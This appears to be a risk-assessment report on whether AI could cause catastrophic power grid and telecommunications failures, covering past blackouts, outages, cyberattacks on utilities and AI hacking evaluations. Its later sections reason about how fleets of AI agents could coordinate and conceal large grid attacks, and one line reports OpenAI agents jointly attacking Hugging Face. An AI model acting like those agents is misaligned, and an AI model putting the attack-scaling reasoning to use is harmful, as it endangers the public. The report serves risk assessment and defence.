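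Many other deaths caused by blackouts are not obviously linked to them. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number expected for the season and weather. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including climbing stairs when lifts stop, slow ambulances and closed pharmacies. Failed phones also delay calls for help.

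Most of the excess deaths in Spain were among women aged 85 and over in the two days after the blackout. Over the whole week, the estimate falls to 72 excess deaths, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but its interval included zero. The blackout probably killed far more than eight people, but the estimates are too uncertain to give a precise number.

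Texas had about 20 excess deaths per million person-days without power, and Spain had about 9. New York had about 11 in 2003, assuming its eight million people lost power for a day. At these rates, a blackout of 700 million person-days would kill roughly 6,000 to 14,000 people. That would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it is far below Saeri and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths. The estimate could be much too low, because all three blackouts were short for most people. In a week without power, hospitals may run out of generator fuel and cities may lose running water, so deaths could rise faster than person-days.

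### Attacks on grid equipment

People have also damaged grids on purpose without AI. In April 2013, gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. Repairs took nearly four weeks, but the operator rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. In December 2022, shootings at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for four days. The state medical examiner ruled one woman's death a homicide after the outage stopped her oxygen machine. In January 2026, arsonists set fire to cables in south-west Berlin and left about 45,000 households without power in freezing weather, some for more than four days.

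If the Berlin attack affected 100,000 people for four days, it caused 400,000 person-days without power, less than a fiftieth of the Iberian total. The attackers had enough skill to damage equipment. To cause a far larger blackout, they would have to damage many widely separated sites before crews could repair or bypass the damage. That takes people, coordination and the ability to avoid arrest, so knowledge is probably not the limiting factor for such attacks.

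Russia has shown how much harm a state can do by attacking a power system with missiles and drones. It began systematic strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022, and the next month President Zelensky said more than 10 million people were without electricity. Later strikes destroyed power stations as well as transformers. In January 2026, strikes left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating in severe frost, and the government declared an energy emergency.

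Rolling outages add up over time. If 10 million people lose power for eight hours a day over 90 days, they go without it for a total of 300 million person-days, about three times the high estimate for India. Yet Ukraine's grid has kept partly working because crews repair it between attacks and other European countries supply electricity and equipment. Russia's attacks have required a large arsenal and a government willing to use it for years, neither of which depends much on AI.

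### Geomagnetic storms

A severe geomagnetic storm could damage grids across a continent without any attacker. Eruptions on the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly changing currents through the ground and long power lines. These currents enter transformers, which then overheat and absorb large amounts of reactive power. In March 1989, such a storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours, or about 2.3 million person-days. The strongest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, happened before power grids existed.

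How long an outage would last after a storm of that strength depends on whether the voltage collapses before transformers burn out. If transformers absorb so much reactive power that the voltage collapses first, the grid shuts down and most of the equipment survives, so restoration might take hours or days. If hundreds of transformers burn out first, recovery depends on how quickly factories can build replacements. The US National Research Council published the pessimistic view in 2008, estimating that the storm would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and that recovery would take four to ten years. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, judged voltage collapse the more likely worst case. The insurer Lloyd's took a middle position in 2013, estimating that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages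 lasting from 16 days to two years.

The Lloyd's estimate ranges from 20 million people without power for 16 days, or 320 million person-days, to 40 million people without power for two years, or about 29 billion person-days, which is about ninety times as many. NERC's view is consistent with what happened in Quebec in 1989, when the grid collapsed before most of its equipment could overheat. But the same storm also ruined a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey, and no modern grid has gone through a storm as strong as the one in 1859. A power failure lasting years across a continent looks unlikely, but its p₀ isn't zero, and it would exceed every financial threshold discussed so far.

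### Data centres as a strain on the grid

The data centres that train and run AI systems add a danger to the grid regardless of how capable those systems are, because they use a great deal of electricity and can stop drawing it almost instantly. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States disturbed the voltage, and data centres' own protective controls cut about 1,500 MW of demand. Frequency rose, voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to intervene to bring the voltage down, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*.

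The loss of 1,500 MW did not cause a wide blackout, partly because the eastern grid is so large. That amount is about 0.25% of the grid's load, based on the Task Force's figures for 2003. The same loss would have been nearly 5% of the combined Spanish and Portuguese load when their grids failed. That collapse showed that rising voltage can be as dangerous as a shortage of power. Data centres tend to cluster in a few areas and respond to a disturbance in the same way, so the amount that disconnects at once could grow as companies build more of them.

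*NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that NERC has analysed numerous such losses since 2022 and that planning studies had predicted none of them. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, a rare and urgent call for grid companies to take specific steps. In it, NERC (2026) found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks of "computational loads", a category that includes AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. AI is therefore only part of the cause, though a growing part.

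The strain an AI system puts on the grid depends on how much electricity it uses and how it uses it, not on how capable it is. A brilliant system that ran on a laptop would put almost no strain on the grid. Testing a model for dangerous abilities therefore cannot detect this risk. According to *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, the seven actions in NERC's alert deal instead with how grid companies model, connect, monitor and control large loads.

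## What brings down telecommunications, and would AI change it?

Phones and internet services often fail while the electricity stays on. The usual causes are a mistake during an upgrade, a cut cable or a defect in software that many organisations share. All of these caused large outages before advanced AI, and hackers have also shut down a national phone network, so p₀ is above zero for failures that cut off millions of people.

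### The parts of a network and their substitutes

A mobile phone connects by radio to a nearby mast. The masts and the lines to homes make up the access network. It has thousands of sites, so a fault at one affects few people, and a phone can often reach another mast. A phone company's core network is a much smaller set of computers and routers that identify customers and direct their calls and data. If the core fails, all the company's customers can lose service even if every mast still works, and the only quick substitute is another company's network.

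Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans. A country with many cables can send traffic around a break, but an island with only one cannot. Satellites can carry urgent messages when a cable breaks, though they have far less capacity. They also rely on central software, and a failure in that software stopped Starlink, the largest satellite internet service, worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025.

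Many organisations also rent computing from a few cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control about 70% of that market, according to TVN24's *Skutki mogą być katastrofalne. Eksperci ostrzegają*. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, people in many countries had trouble with online banking and medical bookings for several hours. Nine days later, an accidental configuration change caused Microsoft's cloud to fail, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft Azure and 365 back after global outage, thousands report access issues* (2025). A customer can keep a spare copy of its systems with a second provider, but that doesn't help if both copies run the same defective software.

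### Operator errors

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile and internet services for about a day, which affected more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, its staff had removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, and the routers crashed under the load. Mobile and home services shared that core, so they failed together. Engineers struggled to coordinate repairs because their phones ran on the same network. Interac, Canada's debit card system, also relied on Rogers, so shops across the country could not take debit payments.

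Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. A burst of routing changes from an outside network made about 90 Optus routers disconnect themselves, and some 10 million customers lost service for up to 14 hours. The Australian regulator later found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number during the outage.

In September 2025 Optus had a much smaller failure that did more harm. An upgrade to a firewall, a device that filters traffic, blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours. Ordinary calls still went through, so the company was slow to notice. Its chief executive announced the next day that three people had died in cases where emergency calls had failed. The count changed as police investigated, and they judged that the failure probably had not contributed to one infant's death.

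A partial network failure can be more dangerous than a complete one. A phone can normally make an emergency call on any company's network, but many phones look for another network only when they lose their own company's signal. During the Rogers outage in 2022 and the Optus outage in 2025, the masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete emergency calls. Switching off the masts would have forced those phones to try a rival network.

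### Cut cables

Companies usually protect against cut cables by keeping a second route. If each of two independent routes is down 1% of the time, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Much of that protection disappears if the backup doesn't work or if one event can break both routes. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled the primary and backup paths for air traffic data in Dallas. Flights at the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, said its contractor L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

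Undersea cables break 150 to 200 times a year, mostly because of fishing gear and anchors, and few people notice. When two cables in the Baltic Sea broke within two days in November 2024, users saw little effect because traffic moved to other routes. Investigators suspected that a Chinese ship's anchor had broken them but did not establish whether the crew had acted deliberately. Tonga, by contrast, had only one international cable. When a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, about 100,000 people lost almost all contact with the outside world for days, and normal internet service took five weeks to return.

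### Sabotage and espionage

The most destructive known cyberattack on a phone company hit Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023. About 24 million customers lost service, many for days. Air-raid warnings failed in some places, and some payment terminals and cash machines stopped working. Ukraine's security service linked the hackers to Russian military intelligence and said they had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. Some customers bought SIM cards from rival companies, whose networks then became congested.

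Hackers can also enter a network without disrupting it. Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government, obtained call records from American phone companies. 72news.ru (2026) reports that another such group, Volt Typhoon, has been inside the networks of US water, energy, transport and communications systems for more than five years. US agencies believe it is preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. A group that can spy on a network may not be able to shut it down, but one that keeps its access for years without using it for sabotage is probably held back by more than a lack of skill, perhaps by fear of retaliation or a lack of motive.

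### Faulty updates and the outages of November 2026

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

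Another worldwide outage began at Microsoft on 12 November 2026. Email and other services that depend on its Exchange Online system were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft traced the outage to a defect in a July fix for its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. Then Teams moved its traffic onto the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, according to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

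Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, even without new traffic. As servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. This cascading failure was much like the overloading of power lines in a blackout. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the worst point. If the other 20% had received all the traffic, each would have had five times its normal load.

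Microsoft 365 has about 430 million users. If all of them lost email for a day, that would be 430 million person-days, about four times the high estimate of person-days without power for the Indian blackout. Most people can cope with a day without email far more easily than a day without electricity. Still, British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, or 7% of van der Merwe's $100 billion threshold.

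On 13 November, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. An L3Harris technician had been installing a router in Arkansas as part of a change from copper wire to fibre. In a preliminary explanation to Congress, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that a fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly, that the technician forced the installation through, and that messages then flooded the network through a backup line (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*).

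L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it the contractor's error and asked his department's inspector general to investigate (MeriTalk, *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). The outage led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights and disrupted over 1.5 million passengers (Shepardson, 2026, *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*). Some radar and radio links kept working, and aircraft already in the air landed safely.

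JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November. Some customers could not use their cards or complete transactions at branches, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Payments between Chase and other banks also slowed, although the other banks' systems were working. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, the bank blamed a software bug, which an FBI official traced to an update released that day. Transactions were posting normally by the evening.

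### Did hurried security work cause them?

Microsoft, the FAA and Chase said they had found no evidence of a cyberattack. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that most of the November failures appeared to result from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. AI had been finding software flaws faster than before, which pressured companies and agencies to fix them quickly.

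The clearest support comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been fixing a flaw discovered with heavy AI assistance. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), this was the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street and NSA sources had given Congress a similar explanation for the wider run of outages. That report relies partly on unnamed officials, and Chase has not said what its faulty update was for.

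The FAA case doesn't fit the Axios explanation. The contractor was replacing a copper line due to be discontinued, and Bedford saw no sign of anything related to AI. Four days before making their broader claim, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had listed the flight stoppage in *Trust, but prepare* as an update to an old system, separately from rushed repairs of flaws found by AI.

Microsoft said that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI" and began with work on network capacity. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not specify the purpose of the July fix when the Associated Press asked. A security motive is possible, but there is no public evidence for one. Hurried defence explains the NSA outage and perhaps Chase's, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains most outages.

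Some experts thought so many failures in one week were too unlikely to be a coincidence. Judging that requires knowing how often such failures happen in an ordinary week. Reporters also pay more attention to small outages after two large ones, and several lists of the November failures include a login problem on the website of the hotel company Marriott.

### Power and communications depend on each other

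Mobile masts need electricity, and many have batteries that last only a few hours. A mast with a four-hour battery would be without power for 12 hours of a 16-hour outage like the one in parts of Spain in 2025. Core network sites usually have diesel generators and can run for days if fuel deliveries continue, but customers still lose mobile service when their nearest masts shut down. After the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, the country's communications regulator found that loss of mains power had caused most of the telecommunications failures, while fire had directly damaged very few sites.

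Grid operators need communications to read instruments, control distant switches and direct repair crews. Many have private networks with their own backup power, so losing the public phone network does not by itself cause a blackout. In 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network. Operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 German wind turbines, but the turbines kept producing electricity. Losing the public network can still slow recovery from a blackout, and a longer blackout drains the batteries at more phone masts.

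### What AI adds to each kind of failure

AI could help most with attacks on core networks and shared cloud services, because both run on software and one flaw can affect millions of people. The hackers who shut down Kyivstar spent at least seven months inside its network first. AI that finds flaws and moves through networks quickly could shorten that time or let less skilled groups attempt something similar. Google said in November 2026 that it had seen attackers use AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no human involved, according to VandeHei and Allen. The Kyivstar hackers succeeded without such help, so AI could assist an attack of that size but is not required for one.

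AI also affects accidents through the number of changes engineers make. Suppose one change in 5,000 causes a serious outage. A company that makes 5,000 changes a year can expect one such outage. If AI finds so many flaws that the company makes 10,000 changes, it can expect two, or four if haste also doubles the chance that a change goes wrong. But the same repairs close off routes for attackers, and AI can check planned changes for mistakes, so AI could lead to more outages overall or fewer.

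AI would help little in cutting undersea cables. Nautical charts already show where many of them lie so that ships can avoid them, and breaking one takes a ship and an anchor. The damage depends on how many other cables a country has and how soon a repair ship arrives. Masts are hard to destroy in large numbers because they stand at thousands of separate sites, but a flaw in their control software could disable many at once. AI could help attackers break into satellite ground systems and modems, as hackers did at Viasat, but they would still need missiles to attack satellites physically or powerful transmitters to jam them.

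AI can also make an outage more harmful without making it more likely. The Microsoft failure affected the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on Microsoft's services. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University warns in the TVN24 article that people who depend on AI for decisions work less efficiently and make more mistakes when they lose access to it. If hospitals come to rely on AI for diagnosis and no longer keep enough staff who can work without it, a cloud failure could delay treatment as well as appointments.

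## Could AI enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the power grid?

Hackers have blacked out large numbers of homes at least twice, both times in Ukraine and without advanced AI. Each blackout ended within hours. Whether AI could help someone black out much of a country for a week depends on what limited those attacks.

### The record so far

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes this as the first documented attack on operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment) to cause a large blackout. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the attackers targeted substations that lower the voltage for delivery to consumers. Crews drove to the substations and switched the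 power back on by hand.

A second attack, in December 2016, hit a substation in Kyiv and left part of the city without power for about an hour. The attackers had written software specifically for grid equipment, but the part of it apparently meant to cause lasting damage failed because of programming errors. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

In late December 2025, hackers disrupted about 30 sites on Poland's grid, including combined heat and power plants and systems that manage wind and solar farms. They damaged some equipment beyond repair, but nobody lost power. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, blamed a Russian state-sponsored group with medium confidence. Dragos thought the attack looked rushed, and it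 could not tell whether the hackers had tried to operate the equipment or only to cut off its communications. The sites were smaller than a large power station, which helps explain why the grid could do without them.

Other hackers have entered American networks without causing any visible disruption. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon has spent years inside US energy and water networks and has caused no known blackout. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) that the country had avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, but that hackers had probably already entered the computer networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting for a moment of their choosing. Utilities usually keep their office networks separate from their control systems, so a hacker inside an office network may still be far from able to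 turn off the power.

A cyberattack may also have caused the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, which happened while US special forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026) attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems rather than to bombs or cut lines. Zonouz is a cybersecurity researcher, but this is a single account of a secret operation. If he is right, and if two million people lost power for half a day, the attack caused a million person-days without power, far more than the two Ukrainian attacks combined.

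### What $100 billion of damage would take

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) equates $100 billion of damage with about a week without power for 100 million people, or 700 million person-days at about $143 each.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was much smaller. If each customer was a household of 2.5 people and the average outage lasted three hours, people lost about 70,000 person-days of power, which would have cost about $10 million at $143 per person-day. The $100 billion attack would be about 10,000 times larger, which agrees with GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude. The ratio would be about 30,000 if every customer had the shortest reported outage, or about 5,000 if every customer had the longest.

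The threshold is hard to reach mainly because the blackout has to last. A two-day blackout would have to affect 350 million people, more than the population of the United States, to reach 700 million person-days. One cascading failure wouldn't be enough, because operators usually recover from those within a day or two. GovAI considers two ways to prolong the blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, such as transformers that are slow to replace, or trigger a cascade and then keep disrupting the grid while operators try to restart it.

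GovAI finds no single technical step that blocks either approach. The limiting factor appears to be coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. As with physical attacks on substations, the attackers would have to disable many sites before crews could respond. They would need people who can break into networks, people who know the equipment at each site, and engineers who can work out which combination of sites matters. They would also have to keep every intrusion secret until all the intrusions were ready.

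A test can show that an AI model writes excellent hacking tools, which raise an attacker's chance of success at each site. But those tools may help much less if the attacker cannot manage a hundred operations at once.

### Who could attack, and who would want to

The most capable states may already be able to carry out an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, according to GovAI. Outside a war, they have strong reasons not to, because the victim could retaliate or the conflict could escalate. If these states together made one attempt every 500 years, with a 50% chance of success, they would cause one catastrophe every 1,000 years on average. If AI raised the chance of success to 90%, they would still cause only one about every 560 years.

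AI could have a larger effect if it changed how often states attack. A government might fear retaliation less if it expected AI to hide its involvement, but it might also see no point in attacking a rival that had used AI to strengthen its defences. GovAI calls the overall effect on risk unclear and limits its claim about deterrence to peacetime. In a war, a state may be willing to attack a grid, but it may also have missiles. Russia's missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than its hackers have.

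Amateurs lack the skill and organisation for such an attack, even when fear of retaliation does not deter them. GovAI argues that an AI system able to guide low-skilled people through a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The system would have to plan a long operation, keep it hidden and carry it out against many defended targets, and those abilities would be useful for much else. A developer that waited for this danger before adding safeguards would therefore wait too long. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, though that does not make the scenario impossible.

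The argument is weaker for attackers between these extremes, such as a smaller state or a well-organised criminal group. They may already have some skilled hackers, and they may worry less about retaliation if investigators would struggle to prove who was responsible. But they don't have enough trained people for a very large operation. If AI can do that work, it could change the risk from this group more than the risk from amateurs or the leading cyber powers.

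### Why $10 billion is easier

At $143 per person per day, a blackout that cut power to 35 million people for two days would reach $10 billion in damage. The North American blackout of 2003, which began with ordinary faults, came close to this.

To cause $10 billion in damage, an attacker would still need to create a disruption about 1,000 times larger than the one in Ukraine. But a single cascading failure could be enough, and the attacker would not have to ruin many transformers or try to stop operators from restarting the grid. That may be why GovAI calls attacks of this size qualitatively easier. GovAI also suggests that attacks of this size may offer more useful thresholds for deciding when an AI system needs stronger safeguards.

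In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion of damage without a blackout, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. It spread from Ukraine to business computers around the world by copying itself between companies. No hacker is known to have set off a cascading failure across a large grid.

### Lloyd's blackout scenario

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates that a four-day blackout caused by a cyberattack would cost $243 billion. In its scenario, hackers damage generators and cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reports that the loss rises to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion in claims, less than a tenth of the total loss.

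Four days without power for 93 million people is about 370 million person-days, so the Lloyd's estimate implies a cost of about $650 per person-day, more than four times the rate implied by GovAI. At $650 per person-day, a blackout on this scale would cost more than $100 billion after about 40 hours. Operators can take that long to recover from an ordinary cascading failure, so attackers might not have to prolong the blackout to cause that much damage.

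The gap probably exists mostly because Lloyd's also counted losses to the wider economy over the following five years. In a middle version of the scenario, these raised the total from about $130 billion in direct losses to $544 billion. If direct losses make up the same share of the $243 billion, they come to about $58 billion, or $156 per person-day, which is close to GovAI's $143. Both rates fall within the range for the 2003 blackout. GovAI's rate therefore looks reasonable for direct losses, but if several years of lost growth also count, a shorter blackout should pass the threshold.

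The Lloyd's scenario was written to work out what insurers would face after a successful attack, and the published version only outlines how the attackers succeed, so it is not evidence that hackers could do this.

### SaferAI's models of attacks on utilities

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI studied attacks that are more common and less destructive. Two of their nine models cover attacks on utilities, and in both, the expected yearly loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. One of the two covers attackers at the fourth of five levels of ability, which range from amateurs to the leading cyber powers. Across all nine models, AI helped most with three of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue: getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. It did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

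A higher expected loss can come from many small attacks, so it is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one. The method also has trouble representing the coordination limit that GovAI describes, because ATT&CK has no tactic for running dozens of intrusions at once. Each model therefore gives the chance of success against a single target. Lloyd's assumed that the attackers had already coordinated the intrusions, so neither study tests whether coordination is the limiting factor.

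### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On one of them, in 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

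The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The tests also favoured the attacker. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, the networks were small, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says the results do not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A utility with poor security may be closer to the test conditions, but an attacker who wants a week-long blackout cannot choose only easy targets.

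AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, although these take an expert only 8 to 12 hours. A grid attack takes much longer than any of these tasks, because the Russian groups that Dragos follows spend long periods inside a network before they act.

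Newer models are stronger still. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI says Astra has reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

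If OpenAI is right, AI can already do much of the technical work that once required a skilled team. The company also says it has strengthened its protections against harmful use. Attackers who cannot get past these protections would have to use other models, including open ones that anyone can download. In a joint assessment with its American counterpart, AISI found that Kimi K3, an open model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

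### How attackers have used AI against utilities

The clearest published evidence of AI use against industrial equipment comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). In August 2026, the five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run machinery in factories, power plants and water systems. They reported no physical damage, but judged that the hackers were exploring possible targets and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. They also wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools, but gave no measurement of the reduction.

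Around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the kind of controller named in the agencies' warning played a key role in the attack. This gives reason to suspect that the hackers used AI-generated scripts, but it doesn't prove that they did so in any of the towns.

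A cyberattack also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) relays The Telegraph's report that Iranian hackers were suspected, and adds that the national power supply was not noticeably affected. Officials have not named the plant or explained how the hackers got in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a security company, told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

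| Event | Reported effect | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Polish grid, December 2025 | About 30 sites disrupted, some equipment ruined, no outage | None reported |
| British power plant, July 2026 | One plant shut for four days | None reported |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Pressure changes and boil-water notices in some towns | Suspected |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Exploration and testing, no disruption reported | Confirmed |

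Only one case has confirmed AI use, and it has no reported disruption. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI wasn't used in the other cases, because utilities rarely publish the details of an attack, and a hacker who uses AI to study a controller or write a script may leave no trace of it on the victim's network.

The experts Sabin interviewed thought AI was reducing the time and knowledge hackers needed, without fundamentally changing how they break in. Mueller said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or work through technical manuals before they could target it. This change helps a group that wants to disrupt a small utility. The attacks in Poland and on American water systems also reached dozens of sites each, the lower end of the number GovAI has in mind. But those sites were small and poorly protected, and a national grid does not depend on them, so the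 number of targets alone overstates how close these attacks came to a catastrophe.

### Could fleets of AI agents supply the coordination?

If coordination is the limiting factor, AI could ease that limit by replacing people. A group with ten skilled hackers cannot prepare a hundred intrusions at once, but it could run a hundred copies of an AI agent. The copies would not need recruiting or training, and they could share what they learned within seconds. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents acted together to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

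*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a general case for this concern, using the example of a skilled criminal whose main constraint is human labour. With AI agents, the criminal can make so many attempts, each costing little if it fails, that even a low success rate is profitable. The argument works well for theft, because each success brings in money even if other attempts fail. But someone trying to cause a week-long blackout needs many successes at about the same time, and a failed attempt may warn the next target.

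Suppose an attacker needs to control 50 sites and succeeds at 30% of those it tries, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. It would have to try about 167 sites. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of alerting defenders, the chance that all 167 go unnoticed is about 85%. That falls to about 19% if the chance of detection per attempt is 1%, and to about one in 5,000 if it is 5%. A large attack's chance of success therefore depends heavily on stealth, which AISI did not measure because its ranges had no defenders. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

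One alert would not necessarily end the operation. Defenders might treat it as a local problem, or understand it but be unable to warn hundreds of companies in time. Agents that work quickly would leave less time for those warnings.

An attacker's odds also depend on whether success at one site makes success at others more likely. Suppose an attacker tries 100 sites and needs to succeed at 50 or more. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the results are independent, the chance of reaching 50 is only about one in 45,000. If every site has the same equipment and flaw, so that the attack works either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 30%. An AI system that found one weakness shared across much of a grid could make the coordination far easier than one would expect from the number of sites.

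Agents would help less with other parts of the work. Choosing which sites to attack requires detailed knowledge of how power flows between them. Utilities do not publish all of this information, and the flows change with the weather, demand and repairs. The attackers would also have little chance to rehearse, because a full test would cause the nationwide blackout itself. The programming errors in the 2016 Kyiv attack show that even experienced hackers can fail with equipment they have studied.

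Large numbers of AI agents could plausibly do the work needed for a very large attack within the next few years, if they cannot already. It is much less clear that they could keep the attack secret or make its effects last. A test of these abilities would need many separate networks, defenders who share warnings, and a simulated grid that operators could restart.

### What would still limit the damage

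The American grid has some protection because about 3,000 utilities run it with different equipment, software and settings, so a tool made to attack one site may fail at the next. AI weakens this protection if it can quickly adapt a tool to each site. The variety also means some utilities are easy targets. Fitzsimmons told McDonnell that some small municipal utilities have only one person working on IT, and that a few of them supply important military bases.

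Crews can also run much of a grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine. If 60 crews each needed two hours per substation, they could visit 300 substations in ten hours. But switching equipment by hand doesn't help when the equipment is broken, and a utility that has automated its substations may no longer have enough staff who can run them without computers.

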